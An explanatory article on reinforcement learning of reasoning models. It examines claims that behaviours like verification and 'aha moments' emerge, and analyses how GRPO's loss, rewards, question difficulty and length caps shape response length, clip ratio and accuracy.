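# Measuring whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning behaviours

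## How reasoning models are trained and what is said to emerge

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the attempts that reached the correct answer. During training, the written solutions often get longer. They also start to contain habits familiar from human problem-solving, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that has failed. Researchers commonly say these habits emerge, because nobody writes them into the training objective.

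The word "emerge" has caused confusion because people use it to make different claims. Some mean that a behaviour became more common, others mean that it did not exist before training, and many assume that the behaviour improves the model's answers. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the training does.

### One step of training

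A language model produces text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Generation stops when the model produces a special end-of-response token or reaches its token budget, called the length cap (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied zero RL training (explained below) to ten models, set the cap at 8,192 tokens during training. A response that reaches the cap is cut off there, usually before it gives a final answer.

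The debate mostly concerns training that starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a maths question, a base model may answer it or continue as if the question were part of a longer document. Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Without surrounding instructions, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Because some base models often fail to answer, developers usually wrap each question in a short template that asks for reasoning and then an answer.

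For each problem, the model writes several independent responses, eight in Zeng and colleagues' runs. A simple rule scores each response 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The working doesn't affect the score, so a response can score 1 despite bad reasoning, or 0 because of a slip in the last line of otherwise careful work.

Most studies in this debate then use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It converts each reward into a score called the advantage:

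advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The group is the set of responses to the same problem. Suppose two of eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. If six of the eight were right, a correct response would get only +0.58, because the mean reward would be higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a GRPO advantage measures a response only against others to the same prompt. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

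Training then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely in their context and the tokens in the rest less likely. GRPO limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The original formula also divides by response length, which has side effects on how long responses grow. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used the same 1-or-0 reward and standardisation within groups.

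GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem or to a "let me double-check" two lines later.

A habit that nobody rewards directly still spreads when it appears in a larger share of successful responses than of failed ones on the same problem. In the earlier group of eight responses, suppose both correct ones and two of the six wrong ones contain a check. The advantages of those four responses add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about 2.3, so the update favours checking. If instead one correct response and three wrong ones contain a check, half of each kind has the habit, the advantages cancel, and the update has no net effect on checking. This simplified sum leaves out response length and the limits on each update, and in a group of eight a habit can coincide with success by chance. The habit also need not have caused the success,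 since perhaps a clean solution is easier to check.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful responses. If this is strictly true, a behaviour with a starting rate of exactly zero cannot emerge, although a very low rate may be enough.

To track how a behaviour changes during training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and give each one the same test. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested twenty checkpoints of their smallest model, one every 50 steps from step 0 to step 950. The step 0 checkpoint is the model before any reinforcement learning, so any claim that a behaviour is new depends on comparing later checkpoints with it.

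### Zero RL training

Zeng and colleagues use the term zero RL training for reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example solutions, so if the examples contain checks and second thoughts, a model that later checks its work may just be copying them.

DeepSeek trained two models in early 2025 that differ in whether they first learned from worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the one most people have used, started with thousands of long solutions, some generated by prompts that explicitly asked for reflection and verification. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's human-like patterns may owe much to how its training data was selected and edited. The argument about emergence concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no such examples, and observations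 of R1 cannot be applied to it without further work.

### The behaviours

The usual vocabulary comes from Gandhi and colleagues, who studied four behaviours in a number puzzle called Countdown. The player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. One of their examples gives 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Working on that puzzle, a model could show each behaviour in a single line:

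| Behaviour | Meaning | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking an intermediate or final result | "Check: 30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32." |
| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that has failed and trying another | "30 + 25 − 3 − 4 is 48, far too big, so drop this and try multiplying." |
| Subgoal setting | Naming an intermediate target before working towards it | "First, make an 8 from 30, 25 and 3." |
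| Backward chaining | Reasoning from the desired result back to the starting materials | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must give 8." |
| Enumeration | Going through the possible cases one by one | "The last step could add, subtract, multiply or divide by 4; take each in turn." |

Zeng and colleagues later added enumeration in place of backward chaining, which they judged irrelevant to their task, probably because most school maths problems ask for the final value, whereas Countdown gives it in advance. The categories also overlap. For example, reasoning back from 32 produces the subgoal of making an 8, and that step could reasonably be classed as either backward chaining or subgoal setting.

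Many papers also use looser terms. "Reflection" or "self-reflection" usually covers verification, backtracking, and any passage that reconsiders earlier steps. "Aha moment" can mean a single such passage, the point in training when these passages become common, or the whole phenomenon.

The reward does not directly score any of the five behaviours. It comes from a program that compares final answers, which cannot detect whether the model checked its work. Researchers call the behaviours emergent in this sense. The term accurately describes the training objective, but it does not establish where the behaviours came from.

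### What DeepSeek reported

The claim that started the debate appeared in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base for thousands of steps to produce R1-Zero. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning between two marker tags. The template asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The developers left out any request for reflection or a particular strategy so that they could observe what developed without it.

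R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, averaged over 16 responses per question. Its mean response length on the training problems grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek-AI wrote that reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches arose spontaneously as responses grew longer, and that these behaviours were "not explicitly programmed but instead emerge" from the model's interaction with the training environment. It also wrote that this development significantly enhanced the model's reasoning. These are claims about how often the behaviours occur, where they come from and whether they help.

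The best-known example is a single response from an intermediate checkpoint. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a gap in the printed text, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then writes that it will go through the problem again step by step. DeepSeek-AI presented this as an aha moment for the researchers too, and as a sign of what a model can work out for itself when training provides only the right incentives.

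The passage is weak evidence. The equation that the model had reached is correct, and it factorises into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a) = 0. The second factor gives the answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1) ÷ 2. So the work shown before the "aha" contained no error and was close to finished, though the omitted lines may contain a mistake. The new attempt starts by squaring both sides, as the first one did, and the published text stops before any answer. The model wrote words of reconsideration, but one response cannot show whether the reconsideration helped or whether the base model would have written something similar.

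### Three claims inside "emergence"

The easiest claim to test is that a behaviour became more frequent. This requires a count at two or more checkpoints, on the same problems and with the same sampling settings. Response length is the crudest measure, since a response can grow for reasons unrelated to reasoning. It is easier to interpret alongside the clip ratio, which is the share of responses cut off at the length cap, and the average length of the responses that the model ended by itself. Counts of reflection words such as "wait", which DeepSeek-AI also used on R1-Zero, measure the behaviour more directly. Alternatively, a second language model, called a judge model, can read each response and label the behaviours in it.

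The claim that a behaviour was absent before training is much stronger than the claim that it became more common, and it requires evidence from the starting model. A rise from 10% of responses to 60% is a large increase in a behaviour that already existed. Small samples can also make a rare behaviour look absent. If a base model backtracks in one response out of 500, a researcher who reads 50 responses will miss the behaviour about nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. In the most famous case, then, at least the reflective wording was already present. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) concludes from the same finding that the presence of reflection cannot by itself define an aha moment. Other base models may differ. Zeng and colleagues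 report that verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from the French company Mistral, rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%.

A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses has the right final answer. Researchers use it to compare what the base model and the trained model can solve when each gets many tries. It tests for new abilities more than new habits, and a model could acquire either without the other.

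Showing that a behaviour improves answers requires evidence about correctness. One approach is to compare the accuracy of responses with and without the behaviour. This is easy to do, but the results are hard to interpret because a model may reconsider mostly when it is already struggling, which would make a useful habit look harmful. Experiments that add or remove the behaviour and then measure accuracy provide stronger evidence. In an early study, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 picture-and-word puzzles and found that a model may reach a better candidate or better evidence midway and then fail to keep it. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 60.2% of such improvements were lost.

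d'Aliberti and Ribeiro count an "Aha!" moment on a problem at a given checkpoint only if three conditions hold: the model consistently failed the problem at all earlier checkpoints, it had rarely changed strategy within a response on that problem until then, and its responses that change strategy at that checkpoint are right more often than its responses overall, by a set margin. They found that such moments were extremely rare. However, their models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and gained only 4 to about 8 percentage points on maths problems during training, while R1-Zero gained 55 points on a harder test. The result is strong evidence that these moments are rare in small models with modest gains, but much weaker evidence about R1-Zero.

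## Response length and the reasons it grows

Response length is the mean number of tokens per response, including responses that hit the length cap. Training software logs it automatically. Zeng and colleagues point out that early studies of zero RL training tracked little besides response length and accuracy.

### Why length looked like reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* called response length "thinking time" and attributed its growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation. Accuracy and reflection rose along with length, so the growth looked like a sign of deeper reasoning. That inference has some support. Each extra token gives the model more computation to spend on the problem, and a model that starts checking its work or making second attempts will write longer responses if nothing else changes.

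Responses can also grow because the model spells out more algebra, restates the question or needlessly rechecks an answer, so greater length alone does not show that it has learned a new reasoning behaviour. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, one of the ten models that Zeng and colleagues trained, length rose from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, and checking became more common. In most of their Qwen2.5 models, length also rose but reflective behaviours did not become more frequent, so the length curves alone would not have distinguished these models from DeepSeek-Math-7B.

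Part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from a change to the training setup. After about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, the developers doubled the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and response length and accuracy both jumped. Cut-off and repetitive responses can also raise the mean length, but the causes below lengthen even responses that the model ends normally.

### How the loss treats long answers

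One cause lies in the formula that GRPO optimises. Liu and colleagues write the objective, which training tries to increase, as follows (the "loss" is the same quantity with its sign reversed):

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

Here G is the number of responses to the problem, |oᵢ| is the length of response i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio starts at 1, and the min and clip terms limit how much the objective can increase as the ratio moves away from 1. The factor 1/|oᵢ| is the one that matters for length, and it turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average.

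In the earlier group of eight responses, two were correct and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. At the start of an update, a wrong response of 500 tokens gets −0.58 ÷ 500, or −0.00116 per token, while one of 2,000 tokens gets −0.00029. The total penalty is the same, but the longer response spreads it over four times as many tokens, so the update discourages each one less. Dividing by length also gives shorter correct responses more credit per token. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong answers to be longer.

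Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") corrects this by replacing |oᵢ| with a constant such as the length cap. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the responses answer correctly. The two wrong responses in the example now each have an advantage of −0.25, which is divided by the same constant for every token, so the 2,000-token response receives four times the total penalty of the 500-token one.

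To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, response length rose with reward at first. It kept rising under GRPO after the reward gains had slowed, but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model performed about as well as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. They also compared the two methods on a Llama model with extra maths pretraining. GRPO raised both its accuracy and its response length, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, while Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

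This is good evidence that the loss can lengthen responses without improving them. It is weaker evidence about the factor 1/|oᵢ| alone, because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once. The early growth also remained after the correction, so something else must have caused it.

Switching to another algorithm may not avoid the problem. The formula for PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of which predate GRPO. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training text has the same fixed length and dividing by it is harmless. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and contains no 1/|oᵢ|, so it is uncertain whether this bias affected R1-Zero.

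Responses can grow longer without GRPO's original length factor, 1/|oᵢ|. The best evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who left this factor out of their loss and still saw length rise in nine of ten models. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time and was already good at the training problems. One of the nine, Mistral-7B, gave longer responses because it produced gibberish, which leaves eight convincing cases.

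However, their loss is not the same as Dr. GRPO. It divides by the total length of all responses in the group, which gives every token in that group the same weight but leaves a difference between groups. If eight responses to one question have 500 tokens each, the divisor is 4,000. If eight responses to another have 2,000 each, it is 16,000. The table compares the weight of a token in a 500-token response with that of a token in a 2,000-token response, given equal advantages:

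| The loss divides by | Both responses in one group | Responses in two such groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length (original GRPO) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| The group's total length (Zeng and colleagues) | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The remaining difference scales the credit and blame for a question by the same factor. This changes how much the question counts, but it cannot favour a long wrong answer over a short one to the same question, so it is an unlikely explanation for the growth in response length in those eight models.

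The effect of dividing by response length, as the original GRPO loss does, seems to depend on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that under this loss, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable. A small model that had already learned to imitate R1's solutions trained stably under the same loss. They trace the difference to the spread of lengths. Among responses to the same question, the standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean for the Qwen3 model and 0.45 times for the other. Dividing by length changes little when all the responses to a question are about equally long.

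The effect may also be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. This is the predicted direction, but an increase of 14 tokens on only 100 grade-school maths questions could be noise.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, think that the length bias has little effect in GRPO, because positive and negative advantages roughly balance within a training step. But the loss still affected length when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, twice with otherwise identical settings. Its responses lengthened under GRPO and shortened under GSPO, a variant that applies its update limits to whole responses instead of single tokens. According to their analysis, these limits discard more wrong responses than correct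 ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates.

### What the reward and the questions do

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen responses in a way that fits the original reading. If longer responses to a problem are right more often than shorter ones, training will favour length, as it favours any other feature of successful responses. In a February 2025 blog post, a month before *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that length grew because training optimised a rule-based reward, not because self-reflection emerged.

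Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer a less flattering explanation, in which failure itself makes responses longer. They start from PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. When wrong answers earn a negative reward, they show that the average loss per token is roughly proportional to

−R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

where T is the response length, R is the final reward minus the network's last prediction, and λ is a setting, often 0.95, that controls how far back through the response the final reward reaches. With R at −0.5, the expression equals 10 ÷ T. That is 0.02 for 500 tokens and 0.005 for 2,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer the sign flips and the shorter response has the lower loss.

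Fatemi and colleagues criticise the earlier account of GRPO for covering only the division by length, since a longer response also adds terms to the sum. But their PPO result depends on the same division, so the two explanations are more similar than they first appear. The advantages in a response add up to about R ÷ (1 − λ) at any length, and the response length T enters the formula only because the loss averages the advantages over the response.

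Fatemi and colleagues picked four olympiad problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate R1, never solved in many attempts. Every response therefore earned a reward of −0.5. During PPO training, responses grew longer and the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. The correlation is weaker evidence than that, because by their formula a longer response has a lower loss whatever made it longer. The more important result is that responses grew longer with no correct answers to reinforce, so the growth can't be attributed to successful reasoning.

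On problems that the model could not solve, GRPO gave every response an advantage of zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained, and responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Under GRPO, wrong answers can therefore push the model towards longer responses only on problems that it sometimes solves. For those problems, Fatemi and colleagues prove that a negative advantage makes the end-of-response token less likely at the point where the wrong answer stopped, so the model becomes more likely to continue. But the same update also makes the response's other tokens less likely, including those that continued it at earlier points where it could have ended, so the proof doesn't establish the net effect on length.

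When they trained on problems that the model solved between 16% and 38% of the time, responses got shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. They expect a similar sequence in larger runs, with responses growing while failures dominate, then shrinking as more problems become solvable. This is a plausible account of zero RL training, but the evidence is indirect because these length experiments started from models that already wrote thousands of tokens per response.

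Some of the results from Zeng and colleagues fit this account. When they gave a reward of −1 to any response without its answer in the required format, Llama-3.1-8B's responses lengthened rapidly and its accuracy did not improve. Mistral-7B, trained on the hardest of three problem sets, rarely earned a reward, and its responses lengthened sharply without any gain in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much stronger model, harder problems brought longer responses and better accuracy, while its responses became shorter on the easiest set. Changing the training questions can even reverse the trend. Under GSPO, the responses of Liu, Yin and colleagues' image-and-text model kept getting shorter when it trained on one mixed science dataset, but got longer when they added a set of harder maths problems.

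Responses don't always get longer under GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about sound learned to write almost no reasoning before its answer, because terse answers earned the reward.

Responses also grow because models do extra checking on problems that need none. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed a set of problems that their model solved in every attempt at the start of training. Such problems have zero advantage under GRPO, yet responses to them still got longer, in both the training and test sets. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on easy problems, and even more so on hard ones. They infer that the model learns to hesitate and verify on hard problems, where this helps, and that the habit carries over to easy ones because the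 same network handles both. They did not train without the hard problems, which would have tested this directly. Still, the zero advantage rules out the simplest alternative, that training rewarded longer answers on the easy problems themselves.

They then tried to shorten the responses. In groups where every response was correct, they truncated any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's mean and scored it again. A response that lost its final answer scored 0, which gave the group a negative example. The truncation affected only about 0.5% of responses. With this method and a training cap of about 4,000 tokens, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean length on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 15,498 tokens to 3,342, while its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 43.1%. The low cap must account for some of the shortening, and further training for some of the accuracy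 gain. With a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the mean length was 5,151 tokens and accuracy reached 52.2%.

### Length and accuracy

Correct responses are usually shorter than incorrect ones, which is evidence against using length as a measure of reasoning quality. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero and measured mean response length by outcome. The figures exclude responses that hit the cap. They are in characters, and a token usually covers several characters, so they cannot be compared directly with the token counts above.

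| Outcome | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| No answer in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. This is some evidence against the idea that GRPO's length factor explains R1-Zero's growth, since that factor should lengthen wrong responses more than correct ones. However, the two ratios aren't directly comparable. R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model had got wrong, so its remaining errors come from a harder set. Leaving out responses that were cut off also removes some of the longest wrong ones.

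Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong responses are longer because hard questions produce both long responses and errors. Suppose, for example, that a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Responses to easy questions are always 500 tokens long and 90% are right, while responses to hard questions are always 2,000 tokens long and 30% are right. Length is unrelated to correctness on any single question, but the average correct response has 875 tokens and the average wrong one has about 1,810.

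In a broader comparison, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct answers were shorter on average than incorrect ones in all four models they examined, on all three benchmarks. On MATH problems, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. Phi-4, a Microsoft model without this kind of long reasoning, averaged 529 and 1,107. They interpret the pattern as a link between brevity and accuracy, but the same caution applies here because the averages don't separate easy questions from hard ones.

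Their training results are better evidence that much of the length is unnecessary. After PPO training on just eight MATH problems, the distilled model's responses to MATH test problems shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while its accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 81.0%. On two competition benchmarks, length fell by 44% and 63%, and accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models with different penalties on length and plotted accuracy against average length. In many cases accuracy rose with length to a peak and then levelled off or declined. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best version with a length penalty scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% at more than 12,000. Truncation doesn't seem to explain the decline, because the pattern persisted in the one model they tested with double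 the response limit, 64,000 tokens, at test time.

The two Qwen3 models were exceptions on the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four maths tests. They kept improving up to the longest lengths tried, and Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues think even the longest versions may have been shorter than the best length for problems this hard. The best length probably depends on the problem and the model.

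Nohara and colleagues also drew many responses to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The share of problems on which it was correct kept rising with length past the peak, even where the accuracy of individual responses had stalled or dropped. At the same time, more of the individual responses differed from the most common answer. A model that writes longer responses may therefore be more capable than its average accuracy suggests, and someone who takes a majority vote over many responses could prefer it to one with shorter responses and higher average accuracy. These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show what would happen if one model wrote more. Finding that out requires experiments that change the length or content of a response directly.

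### What to report

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, recommend reporting the distribution of lengths separately for correct and wrong responses, along with accuracy at several token budgets from 2,000 to 32,000, because rankings can change with the budget. In their runs, an aggressive length penalty did best when the model had 2,000 tokens to answer, but lost its advantage when the budget was generous.

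Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect responses can mislead because the questions in each group change during training. As a model improves, its errors come from harder problems, so its average wrong answer can get longer even if its response length on each problem stays the same. It is better to sort the questions once, by how often the starting model solves them, and track those groups through training. If responses get longer only on hard problems and accuracy rises, that is at least consistent with more useful reasoning, while extra length on problems the starting model always solved is probably waste.

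A length curve should also be reported with the loss, question set, reward and length cap used in training. Batch sizes can matter too. Nohara and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote shorter responses over time when it made many small updates from each large batch of responses, and longer ones when it made a single update per batch. Naming the algorithm doesn't specify the loss precisely enough, so authors should state what the code divides by. Liu and colleagues list the training library verl among those whose PPO code divides by response length, whereas Zeng and colleagues, who used verl, report that its default GRPO code did not.

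## Clip ratio and average stopped length

Mean response length can rise because a model writes longer solutions or because more of its responses reach the length cap and are cut off. To separate these cases, Zeng and colleagues report two other measures in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The clip ratio is the share of responses that are cut off, and the average stopped length is the mean length of the rest. They consider the average stopped length more reliable than the overall mean because cut-off responses are often repetitive or incomplete.

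### The SimpleRL-Zoo set-up

The March 2025 study trained ten base models. Five were general Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems, with easier ones for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on the easiest level of MATH and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Mistral-Small-24B and most of the Qwen models trained on MATH's three hardest levels. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on its format.

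The length cap was 8,192 tokens in training and about 16,000 in evaluation. Zeng and colleagues tested every model on six maths benchmarks every five training steps, and their curves for clip ratio and average stopped length come from these tests. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore counts as finished on the curves, even though it would have been cut off in training.

The term "clip ratio" is ambiguous. The same paper lists "the clip ratio is 0.2" among its training settings, where it means ε, the limit on how far one update can usefully move a token's probability, which is unrelated to response length. The training library TRL also uses similar names for the two quantities. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, it logs the share of cut-off responses as "completions/clipped_ratio" and the average stopped length as "completions/mean_terminated_length", while the metrics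 under "clip_ratio/" concern the algorithm's threshold. Many other authors avoid the ambiguity by using "truncation rate" for the share of cut-off responses.

### Splitting the mean

Write c for the clip ratio, S for the average stopped length and M for the cap. Every cut-off response has exactly M tokens, so

mean response length = (1 − c) × S + c × M

Suppose responses are capped at 8,000 tokens. At an early checkpoint, 2% of responses hit the cap and the rest average 1,000 tokens, so the mean length is 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 8,000 = 1,140. At a later checkpoint, the mean is 2,400. The clip ratio could have risen to 20% while finished responses still averaged 1,000 tokens, since 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 8,000 = 2,400. Or the clip ratio could have stayed at 2% while the average stopped length rose to 2,286. Mean length rises by the same amount either way, but finished responses get longer only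 in the second case.

Each additional percentage point of clipping adds (M − S) ÷ 100 tokens to the mean, which is 70 tokens in this example and would be 150 with a cap of 16,000. A few clipped responses can therefore raise the mean a lot, especially when the cap is high.

The formula holds exactly for any single pool of responses. It can fail for figures averaged over several benchmarks, as in Zeng and colleagues' main curves, because a benchmark with many cut-off responses may also have unusually long finished ones. For such averages, the calculation should be done separately for each benchmark.

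### Results for the ten models

In most of the models, the length cap cut off fewer than 5% of responses while the average stopped length rose steadily. This is good evidence that the models learned to write longer complete responses. These measures don't show what the extra text contained, and in most of the Qwen2.5 models it was not more reflection.

Mistral-7B, the model that started producing gibberish, had a high clip ratio, and its average stopped length fluctuated. Its average accuracy still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly because of gains on GSM8K, so the run would have looked successful to someone tracking only accuracy and mean length.

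Many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses reached its limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model's mean response length fluctuated during training with both GRPO and PPO, but its average stopped length hardly changed. The fluctuations came mainly from changes in the clip ratio. Someone looking only at mean length could have concluded that the model was learning to think for longer and then for less time.

### Training collapse

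Zeng and colleagues also describe runs that collapsed. Two of the causes were discussed above: the format penalty, for Llama-3.1-8B, and overly hard problems, for Mistral-7B. The format penalty also hurt the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, but later in training. That model's responses became much shorter as its accuracy declined, so collapse doesn't always make responses longer.

The third cause was too few responses per problem. With one or four responses per problem, Mistral-Small-24B became unstable, and its responses rapidly got longer without a matching gain in accuracy. With 32 it was stable, and after 100 steps it was about six percentage points more accurate than with eight. Zeng and colleagues suggest that larger groups give steadier estimates of the advantage. Small groups are also more likely to contain only wrong responses, which provide no learning signal under GRPO. If a model solves a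 problem 10% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of four and 3% of groups of 32.

The paper plots accuracy and mean response length for these failed runs, but not the clip ratio, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth in length came from responses that were cut off before they finished.

*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) reports two opposite failures of response length in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K. With one set of rewards, its responses grew until they reached the cap. With another, they shrank to as few as ten tokens, because a reward for answering with a whole number had pushed the model towards writing only digits. The clip ratio would detect the growth but not the shrinkage.

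Later training reports use the clip ratio mainly as a warning of instability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that runs with 10–15% of responses cut off typically became unstable, and performance did not recover without intervention. The recommended recipe kept an 8-billion-parameter model's clip ratio below 5% for more than 90% of training, and a larger model's stayed below 2%. These thresholds come from one group's experiments at a particular batch size, and the link between cut-off responses and instability is a correlation. Cut-off responses may destabilise training by leaving fewer useful examples in each batch, but a model that is already failing may also lose the ability to end its responses.

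The collapse in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) fits the second explanation at least as well. The paper trained a model to suggest concepts that a second model would use to solve problems. Training originally stopped after 200 steps but was later extended. Near step 720 of one run, about 60% of the outputs hit the cap. Around the same time, the randomness of the model's word choices rose sharply and the model drifted further from its reference copy, though these changes were harder to read than the clip ratio.

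### Learning to stop

A high clip ratio at the start of training often occurs simply because the base model has not learned when to stop. Its training text rarely ends just after the answer to an exercise, so it may answer correctly and then write another exercise. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that responses were very long at the start of every run because the models had not yet learned to produce the end-of-response token.

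As a model learns to stop before the cap, its mean response length can fall even while the responses it finishes get longer. For example, if the cap is 8,000 tokens and the clip ratio drops from 20% to 2% while the average stopped length rises from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the mean falls from 2,400 to 2,120.

Learning to finish also raises accuracy. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows this with a second identity. If every cut-off response scores 0, then

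accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of responses. Training accuracy rose from the beginning, but over the first 100 steps the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply, and the overall gain came mainly from fewer cut-offs. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 75% of those are right, which gives an overall accuracy of 45%. If 90% later finish and 65% of those are right, overall accuracy rises to 58.5%. The fall among finished responses need not mean worse reasoning, because responses to harder problems probably enter that group as the model's responses get shorter.

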